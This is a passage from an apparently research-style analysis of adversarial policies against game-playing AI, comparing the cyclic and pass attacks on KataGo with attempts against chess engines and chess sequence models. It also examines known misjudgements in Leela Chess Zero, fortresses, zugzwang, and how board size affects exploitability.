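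This greatly changes the estimate of exploitability. An attacker that wins 40 percent of its games and loses the rest has an average score of (40 − 60)/100 = −0.2, which gives no useful lower bound because exploitability can't be below zero. A win rate of 90 percent gives a bound of 0.8. The agents were the same in both cases, but they would have looked far safer if the work had stopped before the curriculum. The chess experiment stopped at about that point, with no curriculum reported.

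The chess result appears in the September 2020 preprint, but the peer-reviewed paper, published at the AI conference IJCAI in July 2022, omits it without explanation. That paper includes chess only as one of the games played against a random mover. Someone who reads only the final paper learns that the method beat strong Go agents, but not that an earlier version of the method failed against a weak chess agent.

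### Differences between the attacks

The table compares the chess attack with the two Go attacks. Its last column is the cyclic attack by Wang and colleagues.

| | Chess, 2020 (Timbers and colleagues) | Go, 2022 (Timbers and colleagues) | Go, 2023 (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | Beat Stockfish level 5, nothing stronger | AlphaZero agents, 800 simulations per move | KataGo, superhuman |
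| Curriculum | None reported | Same network, search raised from 1 to 800 simulations | Ten networks, then more and more search |
| Auxiliary targets | None reported | None | Opponent's next move, ownership of each point, and others |
| Training hardware | 68 TPUs for one day | 132 TPUs, 100,000 steps | 2,223 GPU-days |
| Result | Beat only the 50,000-step copy | About 90% wins (20% to 40% without the curriculum) | 97% wins at 4,096 visits |

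The attacker chooses the curriculum, the training targets and the budget, and all three favored the Go attacks. The curriculum probably mattered most, since it more than doubled the win rate in the one case where researchers ran the same attack with and without it. A curriculum would have been possible in chess too. The attacker that beat the 50,000-step copy could have moved on to a copy from slightly later in training, much as the Go adversary later progressed through KataGo's old networks.

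The amounts of computing are harder to compare because the attacks ran on different chips. Counting one TPU as one GPU, the cyclic attack used about 33 times as much computing as the chess attack. But the pass attack on KataGo without search took only 20 GPU-days, less than a third of what the chess attack used. That much computing can be enough to find a shallow weakness if one exists and the attacker gets some early wins.

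Auxiliary targets depend partly on the game. A network that loses at Go can still learn from the stones and territory it kept, but a chess attacker has no territory to predict. It could perhaps learn to predict which pieces will survive or how many moves the game will last, but someone would have to test whether this helps it set traps.

A weak attacker can also get its first wins more easily in Go than in chess. Go with a half point in the komi always has a winner, and early networks sometimes misjudge the scoring so badly that a poor player wins by accident. In chess a weak player has to deliver checkmate to win, and its lucky games are more likely to end in draws. This makes exploits of chess engines harder to find through this kind of training, but not necessarily rarer.

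KataGo is far better at Go than the 2020 agent was at chess, yet it lost to adversarial policies, so the chess agent's strength cannot explain why it survived.

One comparison does suggest that chess itself is harder to attack. Even without a curriculum, the Go attacker won at least a fifth of its games against agents searching with 800 simulations, while the chess attacker could not beat a weak agent from early in its training. The chess attacker's lack of a curriculum therefore cannot explain the difference. But this is only weak evidence about the games, because the Go attack used about twice as many chips and Timbers and colleagues had two more years to improve the method.

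Poker results show that a single attack can greatly underestimate how exploitable a program is. Using a menu of 56 bet sizes, a method called local best response won 763 thousandths of a big blind per hand against Slumbot, a strong poker program (the big blind is the larger of poker's two forced bets). When the method's designers, who knew poker well, restricted it to checking or calling until the third round of betting, it won 3,763, nearly five times as much. Nobody has published that kind of tuning for an attack on a chess engine.

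### Plans for Leela Chess Zero

In 2022, Adam Gleave replied to critics in a Reddit discussion titled *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. He wrote that the team that attacked KataGo planned to test a similar attack on other games and systems, such as Leela Chess Zero. They had started with KataGo because they expected it to be among the harder systems to break.

No result for Leela Chess Zero seems to have followed. The team's next paper, by Tseng and colleagues, was also about Go. A search of arXiv for papers from 2023 onward and a general web search found no trained attack on Leela Chess Zero or Stockfish. Neither search separately covered engine forums, Discord servers, theses or news reports. Hobbyists constantly test chess engines and often post their findings in such places, so a small or failed attempt could easily exist there.

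The 2022 Go curriculum used a single network and changed only how much it searched, so an attacker could build a similar one for any engine whose search can be limited, including Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish. The Go experiments also suggest that a serious attempt would need much more compute than 68 TPUs for a day. Even the gift attack, which began from a partly trained adversary, took 6 percent as much compute as training KataGo, and the other successful attacks on strong KataGo networks mostly took more. Using a similar share of the compute behind a current Leela network would be a large project for a university group, but not for an AI company.

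A first successful attack on Leela Chess Zero would probably meet the objection that Gleave was answering on Reddit, where critics said that beating KataGo's network without search had broken one component and left the real system untested. Another participant, icosaplex, noted that engines in competitions typically use millions or tens of millions of visits per move, compared with about 1,500 in KataGo's self-play at the time. The KataGo attackers answered the objection by training against more and more search until the attack worked at those levels. An attack on Leela would have to do the same before it showed much about the engine that plays in tournaments.

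### Arguments from Go to chess

Some people have argued that an experiment on chess is hardly needed. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a LessWrong post about the KataGo attacks, points out that two teams found different exploits against different programs, and calls this strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is intrinsically vulnerable. If that is right, Leela Chess Zero should be vulnerable too, since it uses the same approach.

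A commenter on the post asked how anyone knew that the two teams' exploits were distinct, since the 2022 paper by Timbers and colleagues does not describe what its attacker did on the board. Based on the 2020 text, the most likely guess is that the attacker won at least some of those games with a scoring trick. Such a trick would differ from the cyclic attack but resemble the pass attack, so the two teams' findings would overlap more than the post assumes.

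Both sets of successful attacks were on Go programs, so they are equally consistent with a weakness in the AlphaZero approach and with something about Go. The chess experiment is the only result that could distinguish these explanations, but it failed for reasons that may have little to do with chess. Nobody appears to have published a fair test, which would run the same attacker, with a curriculum and a similar budget, against a Go agent and a chess agent of comparable strength.

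### Attacks on chess models that are not engines

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes another kind of attack, on neural networks that learn chess from written records of games and predict the next move as a language model predicts the next word. These sequence models have no built-in board or list of legal moves. The attacker makes only legal moves and tries to get the model to answer with an illegal one.

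The simplest of its attacks looks one move ahead. For each legal move, it finds the probability of the model's most likely illegal reply, then plays the move for which that probability is highest. Another attack uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts where the pieces stand from the model's internal state, and picks the move after which this prediction is least accurate. A third, from earlier work by Vafa and colleagues, always plays the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability, so that the game moves away from positions like those in the model's training data.

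Like the KataGo attacks, these three use only legal moves and choose them using the victim's own outputs, but none of them trains a player. They try to make a sequence model play an illegal move, which shows that its knowledge of the rules is incomplete. A chess engine can't make this mistake because its program works out the legal moves before it evaluates anything. To exploit Leela Chess Zero or Stockfish, an attacker would have to find positions where the engine picks a legal move that loses.

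## Cyclic groups in Go and the known misjudgements of chess engines

Human players don't find loops of stones especially hard, because they judge them the same way as any other group. KataGo's trouble with loops must therefore come from how its network evaluates them.

### Counting liberties around a loop

David Wu, KataGo's developer, offered an explanation that starts with the convolutions in KataGo's network, in a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong post about the attack. Each layer computes a point's values from the previous layer's values for that point and its eight neighbors, so information about one end of a large group needs many layers to reach the other end, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

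To judge whether a group will survive a fight, the network needs something like a count of the group's liberties. Wu suspects that the layers build this count by passing partial sums along the stones, separately in each direction. At each stone, the layers would add that stone's liberties to the sum from the previous stone and pass the total to the next.

Passing running totals in both directions along a line of stones gives each stone the group's liberty count. Take four stones, A, B, C and D, running from west to east, with 1, 2, 0 and 1 liberties of their own. Going east, A passes on 1, B passes on 3 and C passes on 3. Going west, D passes on 1, C passes on 1 and B passes on 3. Stone B adds the 1 from the west, the 1 from the east and its own 2 to get 4, the correct total, and the other three stones also get 4. Nothing reaches A from the west or D from the east, so the sums settle after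 three steps. Groups with branches work the same way, because the sums from each branch can be added at the fork.

Suppose a loop of 20 stones runs along the edge of a six-by-six square. The opponent has a living group inside the loop and has surrounded it from outside. The loop has two liberties left, so the opponent can capture it in two moves. A count traveling clockwise picks up both liberties in its first lap and stands at 2 after 20 steps. Because a loop has no end stone where the counting stops, the count picks up the same two liberties again and stands at 4 after 40 steps. The count traveling the other way does the same, so adding the two counts at a stone gives 8. KataGo's 2022 network had 40 blocks of layers, enough for at least two laps.

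This is a simplified picture, and the real network needn't store whole numbers. To count correctly, it would have to track where each liberty came from, or which part of the loop a sum had already covered. Wu thinks this is harder to learn and would use more of the network's capacity, and that large loops are too rare to make it worthwhile. He estimates that they occur naturally in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, excluding loops that are safe for other reasons. A notable case occurs in professional Go every few years and usually makes the news. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because they are extremely common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

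However, in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, Wu says that he added a way for KataGo's network to combine information from the whole board within a single layer, and that this made it much stronger. The combined information can show who is ahead or whether there is a fight in a far corner, but probably not which stones form a closed chain, which would explain why it didn't prevent the error.

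### Tests of the explanation

A commenter on the LessWrong post doubted Wu's account because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that the errors appear specifically when a large loop is present. The error had gone away when he edited misjudged positions so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a loop but the inner group stayed surrounded. The error also didn't depend on whether the loop's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the inner group. This is good evidence that the closed shape matters, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice, because any rule of thumb that fails on closed shapes would give the same result.

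Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer, on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a loop and one without. The activations were fairly similar in layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels differed strongly (a channel is one of the numbers that the network holds for every point). They also compared the 2022 network with a later one that had trained on loops, and much the same channels had changed.

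A difference this late in the network is consistent with a calculation that needs many layers to travel around a loop, and training on loops evidently changed this part of the network most. But the comparison doesn't show what the channels represent. They might hold a liberty count, or an estimate of whether the group is alive that is based on something else.

The evidence that loops are rare is stronger. For about two months before Wu wrote his comment, a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play games had begun from cyclic positions, and the network's predictions for many of these positions had already changed dramatically. Wu concluded that loops must have appeared in a much smaller share of the earlier games. He also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo by hand, and all three made the same massive errors. All three are convolutional networks trained by the AlphaZero method, so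 the tests show that the weakness is common but not whether the architecture or the training causes it.

In one of two experiments that changed the architecture, the team behind the KataGo attacks trained convolutional networks with larger kernels, so that each layer covers a wider patch of the board. The problem did not improve. This counts only a little against Wu's explanation, because the networks learned from KataGo's old self-play games and may have picked up the misjudgment from them. A larger kernel would also let a sum go around a long loop in fewer steps, but it would not stop the sum from going around twice.

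In the other experiment, a transformer engine also lost to cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues take this as definitive proof that convolution is not the cause. Wu had said beforehand that he did not know how a transformer would do, and the result is consistent with much of his account. A transformer still has to learn which stones belong to the same chain, and a shortcut that works in more than 99.9 percent of games leaves little pressure to learn anything better. Wu was over 70 percent confident that convolution and scarce data together were the main reason. Scarce data now looks like the more important of the two.

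### What remains unexplained

Nobody has identified the rule that the network uses. Wu is more cautious in the Go Magic interview, where he says people aren't entirely sure why neural networks make this mistake. He also suggests a second cause, involving eyes. Players usually judge an eye by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls at least two of them, the eye is normally false, meaning the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it in.

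This rule fails for a shape called the two-headed dragon, a loop with two eyes that both look false. Each part of the loop touches both eyes, so the opponent can't capture any part while both eyes are open, and the group lives. Wu says this confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

Counting liberties twice makes a dying loop look safe, which is the mistake that loses games to the cyclic adversary. The rule about eyes causes the opposite error, making a living loop look dead. The network may make both errors, and the eye rule could affect how it judges other groups in the same fight, but that rule doesn't explain why KataGo fails to save its own loop.

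Progress in interpreting the networks has been slow. Haoxing Du, who studied the policy network of Leela Zero, reported in the LessWrong discussion that a group had made little progress on a problem related to liberty counting. A commenter on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an article about how Leela Zero's network reads the board, recommends starting with eyes instead. An eye is either there or not, and the network only has to count to two, so researchers would have fewer patterns to tell apart.

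It is also unclear why training on loops doesn't teach the network the general idea. Wu points to the number of combinations, since the groups in a fight can have different numbers of liberties, shared or not, and eyes of different sizes, and sometimes three or four groups fight at once. KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but Wu expects some configurations will still defeat it.

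The gift attack, which involves no loop, supports a broader version of his account. The exact rule against repetition almost never affects which move is right, and Wu found that changing it did not change the network's predictions in the gift positions. In both cases the network seems to have learned something that is nearly always true and then applied it to a rare exception. This kind of mistake is not specific to Go, so chess networks could be expected to make it too.

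### Inconsistent evaluations in chess

A superhuman engine's evaluations are hard to check because no reliable judge is stronger than the engine. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) instead compared the engine's evaluations with each other. They looked for pairs of positions that must have the same true value but that the engine scored very differently. At least one score in such a pair is wrong, although the test doesn't show which. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing, which means running a program on related inputs and checking that the outputs are related as they should be.

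Chess has several pairs of positions that an engine should evaluate the same or nearly the same. Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Swapping the colors, so that White gets Black's setup and Black gets White's, makes no difference in any position. The evaluation should also be the same before and after a player's only legal move, and about the same before and after the move the engine considers best.

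Fluri and colleagues ran these checks on Leela Chess Zero with 400 search nodes per position, which they consider enough for superhuman play. Leela scored each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win).

| Check | Positions | Scores differ by more than 0.1 | By more than 0.5 | By more than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or reflected | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% | Under 0.01% |
| After Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |
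| After a forced move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Colors swapped | 400,000 | 0.07% | Under 0.01% | 0% |

Leela's scores for turned or reflected boards differed by more than 0.5, half the distance between a draw and a certain win, in roughly 180 of the 200,000 positions. This check gave the engine the most chances to fail, because Fluri and colleagues transformed each position several times and recorded the largest difference. They generated these positions at random, without pawns, and such positions are rare in master games. The other three checks used positions from real games.

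The check on recommended moves is closest to what an attacker would need. In one position from a master-level game, Leela put Black's winning chances at 68 percent and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate dropped to 0, because White now had a chance to mate. The full engine, not just its network, made this error with its search running. But a search of 400 nodes is very small compared with one in a tournament game. With 3,200 nodes, the number of failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

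Fluri and colleagues also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps the ones that Leela scores most inconsistently. When Leela searched 1,600 nodes, the algorithm found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling. They report that Stockfish also makes evaluation errors that a novice could recognize.

### Winning moves that Leela's network drops

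*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies one of Leela's policy networks, which has 15 layers, without search. Switching off the contributions of the later layers shows which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped at any given layer.

Sandmann and colleagues gave the network 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single clear winning line, and it solved 88.6 percent. In many of the puzzles it failed, some middle layer had ranked the right move first before later layers replaced it. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles and collected a separate, larger set of 8,648. The winning line ended in checkmate in 45.6 percent of that set, and about half of those were mates in two. The solution included a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of the set, and the network replaced the right move with a quiet one in 68.3 percent.

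One possible reason is that the network had favoured the right move partway through its computation only by chance, without finding the solution. Earlier research had found that this network represents future moves internally, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated its tests on the forgotten puzzles. A simple classifier could still identify the third move of the winning line from the network's activations with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for puzzles the network had solved. The network was therefore still looking ahead on the forgotten puzzles, but something later in it overrode the result.

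They suspected a preference for safe play. To measure it, they took the hand-written terms that Stockfish 8 used to evaluate such things as king safety and threats, and calculated for each layer

$$
\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m .
$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the term $c$. The result is the average change in a term such as king safety when moves are chosen with that layer's probabilities. The early and middle layers favored attacking moves, and the later ones increasingly favored protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

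To test whether the network's preference for safety caused the failures, the researchers changed its activations at layer 13 so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the larger set of forgotten puzzles, and the share it solved of the original 10,000 rose to 92.4 percent. At the strength of change that worked best, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The preference therefore causes many of the errors, but it is often useful, and puzzles are a biased test because the best move is so often a sacrifice. The researchers ran these tests on only one network, but they found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks too.

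These are errors of the policy network, and the rest of the engine is well placed to correct them. In 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value network preferred the position after the right move to the position after the policy network's move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, it gave the right move an average of 93.1 percent of its visits. With enough search, the full engine also solved the puzzles in normal play, though it needed more search than it would have if the last layer hadn't overridden the solution.

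KataGo's error with cyclic groups is worse because both its policy network and its value network make it. The policy network gives the rescuing move a low probability, and the value network rates the group as safe without it, so the search is unlikely to explore that move further.

The puzzles tested only whether Leela finds its own winning moves. The same network supplies the priors for the opponent's replies, so it would presumably underrate an attacker's sacrifices as well. That would be more dangerous than missing its own, because Leela might allow a sacrifice that its search had barely examined. Puzzles in which Leela moves just before the sacrifice and has to prevent it would test this.

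### Chess from shuffled starting positions

Chess960 uses the normal pieces and nearly the same rules as standard chess, but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start, so players can't rely on memorized openings. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes transformers trained to play chess without search. One of them, with 9 million parameters, reached a blitz rating of 2054 in standard chess but only 1539 in Chess960, playing against other programs on Lichess. A player rated 515 points below an opponent is expected to score about 5 percent. The two ratings come from different groups of opponents, so the real gap could be somewhat larger or smaller, but it is unlikely to be small.

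In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect six strategic concepts from the activations of a larger version of the network, with 270 million parameters. They then applied the classifiers to 240 Chess960 positions. With the best of three methods, accuracy at detecting a knight outpost, a protected square for a knight in enemy territory, fell from 84 to 72 percent.

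The team describes the overall drop as 10 to 20 percent, but the drops it lists range from 1 to 12 percentage points and average about 8. The classifiers were trained only on standard positions, which may explain part of the drop. The ratings are better evidence that the network plays worse in positions that look unfamiliar. Both results concern networks without search that learned from Stockfish's evaluations, and neither shows how Leela or Stockfish would do.

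### Fortresses, locked pawns and zugzwang

Chess players know several kinds of position in which a normal evaluation can mislead. The three examples below come from the rules and basic endgame theory, not from tests of engines. They use standard coordinates, with files lettered a to h from White's left and ranks numbered 1 to 8 from White's side.

A fortress is a position in which the side with less material can't be beaten. Suppose Black has only a king, on a8, and White has a king on b6, a pawn on a6 and a dark-squared bishop. White is a bishop and a pawn ahead but can't win, because the pawn has to promote on a8, a light square that the bishop can never attack. If the bishop guards b8, Black is stalemated. If it doesn't, the black king moves back and forth between a8 and b8, and pushing the pawn only leads to stalemate or loses the pawn.

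An engine can look this small position up in an endgame tablebase, a database of exact results for every position with few pieces. Larger fortresses are harder to judge because each line the engine searches ends with the extra material still on the board, so it evaluates every line as winning. No single move refutes this evaluation, so the engine would have to detect that none of its lines make progress.

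Some networks recognize at least some fortresses. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a position in which its network, CF-240M, chose the only drawing move and evaluated the position as a draw. This is one example, selected to show the network's strengths, so we can't infer from it how often such networks evaluate fortresses correctly.

Locked pawns can create a fortress across the whole board. Suppose White has pawns on a4, c4, e4 and g4, and Black has pawns on a5, c5, e5 and g5. Each pawn blocks the one opposite. The white pawns guard b5, d5, f5 and h5, and the black pawns guard b4, d4, f4 and h4, so neither king can get through. If Black also has a dark-squared bishop, it can't attack the white pawns, which all stand on light squares. White can move the king between light squares forever, so the extra bishop doesn't help Black win. The position has 11 pieces, too many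 for any complete tablebase.

Chess players, unlike Go players, can't pass. A player is in zugzwang when they would be fine if they could pass, but having to move spoils their position. For example, suppose White has a king on e6 and a pawn on d6, and Black has a king on e8. If Black has to move, White wins. After the black king goes to d8, White pushes the pawn to d7, Black's only move is to c7, and White's king goes to e7 and escorts the pawn to promotion. If White has to move, the game is a draw. Pushing the pawn gives check, the black king goes to d8, and White must either abandon the pawn or protect it by moving the king to d6, which is stalemate.

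To evaluate a zugzwang position correctly, an engine has to take account of whose turn it is. Zugzwang also affects null-move pruning, a common shortcut in alpha-beta search. The engine searches the position as if its opponent had a free move, and if its own position is still good enough, it skips the line. This assumes that moving is always at least as good as passing, which is false in zugzwang, so programmers usually switch the shortcut off in endings with few pieces.

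### How the chess cases fare as exploits

An exploit requires a class of positions that the engine misjudges and a way to steer the game into one. The error must also persist through search and be large enough to decide the game. KataGo's misjudgement of cyclic groups meets all four conditions, but no misjudgement by a chess engine is known to meet them all.

| Case | Where the error lies | Class of positions | Steering | Survives search | Decides the game |
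|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent evaluations | Full engine with little search | No common feature known | Not shown | In some cases | In some cases |
| Forgotten puzzles | Policy network alone | Yes, mostly sacrifices | Not shown | No, given enough search | Often |
| Chess960 | Networks without search | Yes | Not in standard chess | Not tested | Probably |
| Fortresses and locked pawns | Evaluation, and probably the full engine | Yes | Plausible | Plausible | Usually costs only a draw |
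| Zugzwang | Evaluation and search shortcuts | Yes | Difficult | Rarely | Sometimes |

As far as anyone knows, the inconsistent evaluations fail the first condition, because they are scattered across hundreds of thousands of positions and share no pattern that an attacker or a human could learn. The genetic algorithm makes it easier to find more of them, but the positions it finds need not be reachable in a game. An attacker would need to restrict its search to positions that Leela's own moves lead to.

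Forgotten puzzles fail the third condition because Leela finds the right moves once it searches enough, though an attacker might still find rare sacrifices that the search reaches too late. The Chess960 weakness fails the second because an attacker cannot create a shuffled starting position in a standard game. It would matter for an engine that plays Chess960 if it remains when the network is combined with search, which still has to be shown.

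Zugzwang tends to fail the second and third. It decides games mostly when few pieces are left, and by then a weak attacker would normally have lost. Engines can also search furthest in those positions, or look up the answer.

Among the known misjudgements of chess engines, those involving fortresses and locked pawns most resemble KataGo's errors with cyclic groups. The error can last for dozens of moves, more search may not reveal it, and an attacker can sometimes give up material to reach such a position on purpose. But the error doesn't lose the game by itself. An engine that is a bishop ahead and can't break through keeps its bishop and draws, whereas KataGo loses dozens of stones and the game when it misjudges a cyclic group. To win, the chess attacker would need the engine to overreach while trying to break through, for example by giving up a pawn it needed for defense.

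## Board size and the reach of tactics

The second condition for an attack is that the attacker can steer the game into a position the engine misjudges. The cyclic adversary does this very reliably. Wang and colleagues examined ten games the adversary lost to KataGo, and in all ten KataGo had still built the loop, or a loop with one stone missing. KataGo broke through the encirclement in six of them, and in the other four the adversary could have captured the loop but let it escape.

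Building the loop is usually not a mistake, so KataGo is easier to steer into it. In one game against KataGo at 100,000 visits per move, Pelrine had arranged the stones by move 95 so that KataGo's best move was to close the gap in its own loop. Some of the adversarial programs that Tseng and colleagues trained set up a small group early and let KataGo claim the area around it. Others claimed the area themselves and waited for KataGo to invade, which cut off the small group and completed the loop.

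Chess may be harder to steer in this way because it is a smaller game, or because its fights are shorter and leave a losing player less time.

### How large the games are

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) gives sizes for Connect Four and 7-by-7 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The other figures in the table are the usual rough estimates. Shogi, or Japanese chess, is between chess and Go in size.

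| Game | Board | Legal moves per turn | Length in plies | Possible positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 42 cells | At most 7 | At most 42 | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Hex, 7 by 7 | 49 cells | At most 49 | At most 49 | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Chess | 64 squares | About 35 | About 80 | 10<sup>45</sup> |
| Shogi | 81 squares | About 80 | About 115 | 10<sup>70</sup> |
| Go, 19 by 19 | 361 points | About 250 | About 200 | 10<sup>170</sup> |

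Some sources give 10<sup>172</sup> as the number of Go positions. That figure counts every arrangement in which each of the 361 points is empty, black or white (3<sup>361</sup> ≈ 10<sup>172</sup>), but only about one in a hundred of these is legal.

Self-play covers almost none of the possible positions in either Go or chess, so an engine for either game has to generalize from what it has seen. KataGo's 2022 network had learned from about 56 million games. At 200 positions per game, that is roughly 10<sup>10</sup> positions, or one in every 10<sup>160</sup> possible Go positions. A chess engine trained on as many positions would have seen one in 10<sup>35</sup>. Go's larger number of positions is therefore weak evidence that self-play leaves far more of it unexplored.

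How often a type of position appears in training matters more than board size. Wu estimates that loops appear in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, which could still be tens of thousands of games out of 56 million. Loops had therefore probably appeared in KataGo's training before 2022, but too rarely for it to learn to judge them. Board size only indirectly affects how often a position appears, and a game with a small board can have rare shapes too.

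### Reach in space and time

A rook or a queen can cross an open chessboard in one move. If the evaluation misses a threat from the far corner, a search of one or two plies will still find it. Long-range threats also occur in almost every chess game, so a network that handled them badly would lose many training games and learn to do better. In Go, a stone never moves, and it directly affects only the points next to it. Distant parts of the board affect each other mainly through long connected groups, whose liberties can lie many points apart. The opponent has to fill those liberties one at a time, and each move can look harmless.

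Wang and colleagues describe one game of the cyclic adversary. KataGo played Black, searched 1,600 visits per move, and put its chance of winning above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary started a small square group in one quarter of the board that would normally be judged dead. Elsewhere it played close to the edge and left the center to KataGo. Wang and colleagues suspect that this made the adversary's later moves in the center easier, because KataGo rated its position there as strong and ignored them. From move 74 the adversary used its "dead" stones to surround KataGo's group in the top left, which took more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have saved the group at move 189 with a move that someone who had played for a few months might have found. It played elsewhere, and the group could no longer be saved. The game went on for another 109 moves.

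The last stage of the trap is much shorter than the preparation. Wang and colleagues counted the moves from KataGo's last chance of winning to the capture in 25 games that an earlier version of the adversary had won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and in 25 that the final version had won at ten million. The gap averaged 6.4 moves at 1,600 visits and 8.4 at ten million. Six of the games at 1,600 visits had a gap of only three moves, but none at ten million had a gap below five. The adversary had probably learned to set deeper traps while training against more search. The gap can be far longer. By move 189 of a game that Pelrine played against the KataGo bot on KGS, the loop could no longer be saved, although it still had several liberties, and it was captured only around move 237.

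In a well-known chess trap called Légal's mate, by comparison, the loss comes three plies after the mistake. After 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 d6 3. Bc4 Bg4 4. Nc3 g6, White plays 5. Nxe5 and leaves the queen on d1 to Black's bishop. Black makes the mistake of taking it and is now far ahead in material. White's bishop captures the pawn on f7 with check, the black king has only one legal move, to e7, and White's other knight gives checkmate from d5.

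Strong chess engines routinely search much deeper than eight plies, but Go has many more lines of that length. With 35 legal moves per turn, chess has 35<sup>8</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>12</sup> sequences of eight plies. Around move 190 in Go, about 170 points are empty, which gives 170<sup>8</sup> ≈ 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> sequences, some 300,000 times as many. No engine examines them all, so the result depends on which lines it skips. Board size probably helps the attacker most here, because a rescuing move is one of about 170 and nothing directs KataGo's search to it.

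Short tactics decide most chess games, but in some endings with seven pieces, the stronger side needs more than 500 moves to win even with perfect play.

### What a losing player can still do

The adversary in the example was objectively losing for about 180 moves, but this did not affect the result. A Go player who is 200 points behind can keep playing, just like one who is two points behind. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists sample games that lasted between 306 and 553 moves. When the trap failed, the adversary lost by 127.5 to 282.5 points on a 361-point board, and it usually won by more than 100 when the trap worked.

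A Go player can sometimes pass on its first few moves and still win. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that does this against the engine from their nine rounds of attack and defense. It won 91 percent of its games when the engine used 512 visits per move, but only 5 percent at 4,096. (When the adversary had Black, the engine could have passed too and won on komi, but one of its settings prevented this.) Wasting moves is riskier in chess. If Black spends the first three moves pushing the a-pawn, White can play e4, Bc4 and Qh5, then checkmate on f7 with the fourth move.

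An experienced Go player who followed the games reports that the adversary often blundered several times in positions it had already won, and was losing again before it finally made the capture. It still won because KataGo missed these blunders too. Human players who use the attack tend to eliminate the opponent's chances of recovering once they are winning.

An adversary's room to set a trap depends partly on how the leader plays. Wang and colleagues suggest this is why their adversary, as it trained further, stopped reliably beating the very early KataGo network it had beaten first. They think this network made more defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the group, not that it understood the danger better. The stronger networks made fewer defensive moves and were easier to trap.

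In chess, the leader can end the game early by attacking the king or by trading pieces of equal value. Trades make a fixed advantage count for more. Ignoring pawns, if White has a queen and two rooks against a queen and one rook, trading the queens and a pair of rooks leaves White with a rook against a bare king, which is enough to force checkmate. Each trade also removes a piece that the losing side could have used in a trap. In Go, the nearest equivalent is to make one's groups safe one by one, but KataGo has no reason to do that for a loop it already evaluates as safe.

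This argument is convincing for open positions but weaker when the pawns block each other, because the leader may find no way to reach the king or force trades. The fifty-move rule then allows nearly a hundred plies of maneuvering between pawn moves or captures, about as long as the adversary took to surround KataGo's group in the example. In the King's Indian Defence, a common opening, the central pawns often lock, and White breaks through on one side of the board while Black prepares an attack on White's king on the other. Black can be losing on the side where White breaks through, even losing material, and still win by checkmate.

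In an online blitz game in 2008, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of the time, by keeping the pawns blocked. Rybka evaluated its position as better, gave up material to avoid a draw by the fifty-move rule, and lost. Its own choices led to the loss, much as KataGo's do when it fails to defend its loop. Rybka had a hand-written evaluation and searched far less than Stockfish does now, so the game is not evidence that current engines would make the same mistake. But it does show that the weaker side in chess can have enough time to set a trap. That side first needs the engine to let the position close, and an engine that is ahead can often open it by exchanging a pawn.

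### Smaller boards and other games

If board size were the main reason for KataGo's weakness, the weakness should fade on smaller boards. But a loop does not need much space. The final adversary from the nine rounds of attack and defense favored a small diamond of stones as its inner group. A loop around such a diamond fits in a five-by-five square, and the attacker's outer ring can fit in a seven-by-seven one.

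Tseng and colleagues found that their transformer engine misjudged loops on boards as small as 11 by 11. Such a board has 121 points and about 10<sup>57</sup> positions, more than chess and fewer than shogi. The same network plays on every board size, though, so it may have carried the error over from larger boards. They also tried the attack on boards from 7 by 7 to 18 by 18, attributed some of the wins on small boards to komi, and recommended at least 13 by 13 for future work. Komi is worth far more when there are fewer points to win, so a player can win on a small board without any trap.

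A 9-by-9 board would be a better test of whether the number of positions matters. It has about 10<sup>38</sup> positions, fewer than chess, and an engine trained only on that size could not have learned its errors on other board sizes. If an adversary that loses to amateurs beat such an engine by capturing the engine's loops of stones, the number of positions could no longer explain why no comparable exploit of chess engines is known.

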